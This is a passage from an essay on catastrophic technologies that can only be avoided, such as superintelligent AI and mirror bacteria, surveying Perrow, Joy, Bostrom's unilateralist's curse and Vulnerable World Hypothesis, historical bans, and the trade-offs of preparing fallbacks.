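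Supporters of a ban on superintelligent AI and supporters of safeguards disagree largely about whether anything would work once such AI is built. Even if the supporters of a ban are right, several companies and governments would have to stop developing it, and they expect enormous benefits from continuing. Avoidance isn't the only response to nuclear weapons, because governments can make their use less likely and some people would probably survive a nuclear war.

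The worst case is a danger that people can only avoid but that somebody will start anyway. Asking everyone to abstain then protects nobody, so people would have to reduce the number of actors able to start it or find a defence that works once it has started.

### What Perrow would abandon

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar comparison in his 1984 book on industrial accidents. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. In complex interactions, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In tight coupling, each failure quickly causes the next, leaving operators no time to step in. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, contrasts these systems with an assembly line, where a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with other parts. People can also loosen a system's coupling,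 as they did in air traffic control by introducing rules for keeping aircraft apart.

Perrow then weighed how catastrophic each technology's accidents could be against the cost of doing without it:

- He would abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power.
- He would restrict DNA research and some shipping.
- He would tolerate chemical plants, aircraft and mining, while improving them.

He summed up the message of the worst accidents as "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities" (quoted in *normal accidents*, a slide from the internet research centre CAIDA).

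His reason for abandoning a technology resembles the first condition, since he thought better training and design could not make some systems safe enough. But he didn't require that every response to an accident would fail, and he included nuclear power even though people can contain and survive a reactor accident. His sorting also leaves out the second condition. A country can remove the danger from its own reactors by closing them, even if its neighbours keep theirs, but if it alone gives up mirror bacteria, it is still exposed to everyone else's.

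Superintelligent AI is hard to place in Perrow's scheme because the possible catastrophe and what we would lose by going without it are both extreme. Perrow could also study many real accidents, which nobody can do for extinction.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Perrow wrote mostly about technologies already in use. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that people should give up some technologies before they finish developing them. He called this relinquishment.

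Joy worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, because their products might copy themselves. A nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large industrial effort, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass destruction with these newer technologies. He also doubted that defences would be ready in time, and thought they could be as dangerous as the threat. For example, he pointed out that tiny machines proposed for hunting down runaway replicators might attack living things instead.

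His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons. These weapons would take enormous effort to create but would then be easy for other countries and terrorists to copy, so the United States would be safer without them. The same reasoning applies to mirror bacteria, since the first would be far harder to make than the next.

Joy admitted that enforcement would be difficult. Companies would do much of the research, and the same research could have both peaceful and dangerous uses. Inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer systems, which would conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

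In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead. If he was right, avoidance can only be temporary.

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes a position between Joy's and Kurzweil's. He thinks that a halt to all technological development is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he thinks it can make sense to give up particular lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make nuclear weapons easier to build. He finds it hard to see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that risk.

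His more general proposal, which he first stated in 2002, is differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people eventually develop every technology they can, because the order in which they develop them still matters.

Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 20 and the defence against it in year 30, with a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is about 18%. If people delay the danger by five years and bring the defence forward by three, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 4%. (These figures are invented.)

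The principle works best when people can develop a defence. If avoidance is the only response, there is no defence to speed up, and slowing the dangerous technology only buys time. Bostrom accepts that the principle alone can't solve the problem when protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction. Safety research might eventually provide protection against superintelligence, but nobody has a plausible way to protect whole ecosystems from mirror bacteria, so applying the principle there may only delay the danger.

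Avoidance also requires people to judge technologies before they exist. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If nobody could predict the colours at all, nobody could choose a safer order in which to draw the balls. He therefore supposes that the balls also differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour. People can judge the danger fairly well for a bioweapon, but poorly for most basic research.

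### The unilateralist's curse

Abstention can fail even if everyone wants what is best for the world. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that can each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for all of them.

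If N actors decide independently, and each has a probability p of going ahead, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With twenty actors who are each 5% likely to proceed, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

| Chance that each actor proceeds | 5 actors | 20 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance that any of twenty actors proceeds below 1%, each would have to be less than about 0.05% likely to proceed. The total chance also grows over time. If each of the twenty has a 0.1% chance of proceeding every year, the chance that at least one does so within fifty years is about 63%.

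These figures assume that each actor decides independently. Scientists who read the same evidence may make the same mistakes, and if all twenty always decided alike, the first figure would fall from 64% to 5%. But a laboratory that hears a rival has started may also drop its own objections and go ahead.

Bostrom and colleagues explain the curse with a model in which each actor estimates a project's value with a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the project is worthwhile. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with twenty it is 97%. The most optimistic actor decides for everybody, so a harmful project can go ahead even though none of them is selfish or biased towards action.

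Actors can counter this by sharing evidence, by holding a vote and accepting the result, or by requiring a higher estimate before they proceed. An actor can ask what it would be reasonable to believe if all the others had decided against the project. In one version of the model, a single actor should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero, but if there are four actors, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 1.

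The objection that dissenters are often right has little force against a rule for irreversible dangers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. People may also remember the successes of such dissenters better than the failures, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest. The rule should still make an exception for people who report violations, since a ban may depend on them.

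The curse also works in reverse when one actor can block something. If a treaty can't take effect until every signatory ratifies it, a single mistaken government can stop it. A ban on a dangerous technology therefore shouldn't require everyone's consent to take effect, even though it may not work unless almost everyone complies.

Messages to extraterrestrials are a real example of the problem. Nobody knows whether sending them is safe, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can do it. According to Baum, astronomers sent a powerful message from the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico in 1974, and others have since sent several to closer stars. He mentions a controversial argument that nobody should send high-power messages until people understand the risk better. He helped assess one later project, which funded the assessment, and found no significant risk because its signals were no stronger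 than ordinary radio leakage.

### Going ahead for fear of a rival

People can also abandon restraint when their circumstances change. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that German scientists were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

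Bostrom describes a harder choice, in which physicists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted everyone to wait. But they might have feared that Hitler would not, and decided that a 1% risk was better than a German monopoly on nuclear weapons.

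Sharing evidence wouldn't solve this problem, because everybody could agree about the danger and still go ahead. Each government would need good reason to believe that its rivals had stopped. So avoidance depends on whether governments can check on one another, as well as on how many have to abstain. A small group of rivals that can't inspect one another may abstain less reliably than a larger group that can.

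### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In the urn comparison, people can draw balls but can't put them back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned physics research or confiscated glass, but the secret would have spread and somebody would have destroyed a city. People were lucky that nuclear bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

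His Vulnerable World Hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
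- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the danger from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. Destroying civilisation might take one such person or thousands, and halving their number helps only if it brings the total below the number needed. If that number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three powers of ten, the chance of this is about 10%, or about 5% if the scale spans six.

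He concludes that only two changes could protect the world against most such inventions: extremely effective policing within each country, and a global authority able to settle the most dangerous disputes between countries. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would analyse the recordings as they arrived. Officers would review anything suspicious and could send police or a drone. He calculates that, at $140 per person per year, watching the whole world would cost less than 1% of its GDP.

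Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He says the hypothesis is a reason in favour of such powers, but he does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He concedes that surveillance could help despots crush rebellions and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government could also fall under the control of a harmful ideology, with no other state left to show a better way.

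Humanity could recover from losing 15% of its people, but a world dictatorship that used surveillance to stay in power forever could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition. Using surveillance to prevent devastation could therefore increase existential risk.

Surveillance would also make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass destruction, which is about 8,200 people worldwide. A system that caught 99.9% of them and wrongly accused only 0.1% of everyone else would accuse 8.2 million innocent people, about a thousand for every dangerous person it caught. It would still miss about eight dangerous people, which is too many if a single person could destroy civilisation.

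Restricting research could also delay the remedies. Better vaccines and protective equipment would make an engineered virus less dangerous without surveillance. This is a good argument for research on defences, but such research can't help against a danger for which no defence is possible.

None of the dangers in the table yet requires surveilling everybody. Governments can watch the places where the dangerous work would have to happen, such as the largest data centres and the suppliers of mirror-DNA components. Bostrom suggests similar measures for ordinary biotechnology, including having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Such measures limit how many actors can start a catastrophe, but they stop working if the technology becomes cheap enough for anyone to use at home.

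Bostrom doubts that governments would act in time if they waited for a clear threat before doing more. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real danger. Removing most of their weapons would also have saved them more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

### Can people stop a technology?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that leading writers on existential risk too readily assume people can't stop a technology. Some think all important technologies will eventually arrive, some think military and economic competition makes powerful technologies almost certain, and others think trying to stop them would be a poor use of effort. All three views lead people to neglect bans.

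Cremer and Kemp also question why differential development should be easier than a ban. A ban or a moratorium is simpler, because supporters of differential development would have to predict years in advance which technologies will be dangerous, then speed up some and slow down others across the world, even though many depend on one another.

The criticism only partly applies to Bostrom, who favours giving up some dangerous research, but the gap it identifies is real. Showing that people can't stop all technology doesn't show that they can't stop a particular one. But bans need enforcement too. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments often use emergencies to seize lasting powers, and that the United States responded to the nuclear threat by becoming more secretive and giving its president sole authority to launch a nuclear attack. A ban that relied on intrusive monitoring could have similar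 effects.

They cite the 1976 ENMOD Convention, which bans hostile uses of environmental modification, as an example of successful restraint. The United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and the treaty seems to have curtailed further research into such methods. However, it still allows peaceful weather modification, and the weapon that armies gave up was of doubtful value.

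In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists also agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the pause held until participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines in February 1975. It worked among a fairly small group of experts and lasted less than a year. The scientists expected to resume the research, so the pause is weak evidence that people can give something up permanently.

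Joy's example, biological weapons, is more serious. The United States gave up its programme before the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons for all members. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly built a huge programme, and the treaty had no inspections that could have exposed it. Avoidance as a whole failed, though American restraint may still have made the United States safer.

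Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected, and only nine states have them. Treaties helped, and so did the difficulty of producing the material for a bomb.

People have therefore held back when they lost little by doing so, when the work was difficult, or when the pause was short. Mirror bacteria fit this pattern quite well, but superintelligent AI does not, because companies expect large profits from it and governments expect military advantages. The historical record may also understate how often people hold back, since a technology that people quietly decided against often leaves no history.

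### Preparing for avoidance to fail

Preparing for abstention to fail seems sensible, but it could make people less determined to abstain or make a dangerous act look more acceptable. Similarly, governments that expect geoengineering to work as a fallback might put less effort into cutting emissions. Baum writes that people increasingly considered geoengineering out of despair over the failure to cut emissions, so in that case the failure came first.

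Whether a fallback is worthwhile depends on how much it improves the chance of survival and how much it weakens restraint. If q is the chance that someone creates the danger and L is the chance of extinction if they do, the overall risk is q × L. Suppose q is 4% and L is 50%, so the risk is 2%. A fallback that lowers L to 40% reduces the risk unless it raises q to 5% or more. If L instead starts at 95% and the fallback lowers it only to 94%, the risk rises once q exceeds about 4.04%, so even a slight loss of restraint makes extinction more likely.

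The fallback problem is therefore most serious when avoidance is almost the only response. People would have no reason to relax if they understood how little the fallback could do, but they may overestimate it. A government that announces a stockpile of medicines against mirror bacteria should also say plainly that the medicines could not save crops or wild animals.

Preparations can also alarm rivals. Schelling feared that rearmament plans would do so in a disarmed world, and secret research on defences against mirror bacteria might do the same.

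Some preparations mostly avoid these problems. Emergency food supplies would help after many disasters without bringing anyone closer to building a mirror bacterium or a superintelligent machine. Other preparations require part of the dangerous technology. Mirror phages, for example, would reproduce only inside mirror bacteria, so researchers couldn't fully test them without first creating the bacteria.
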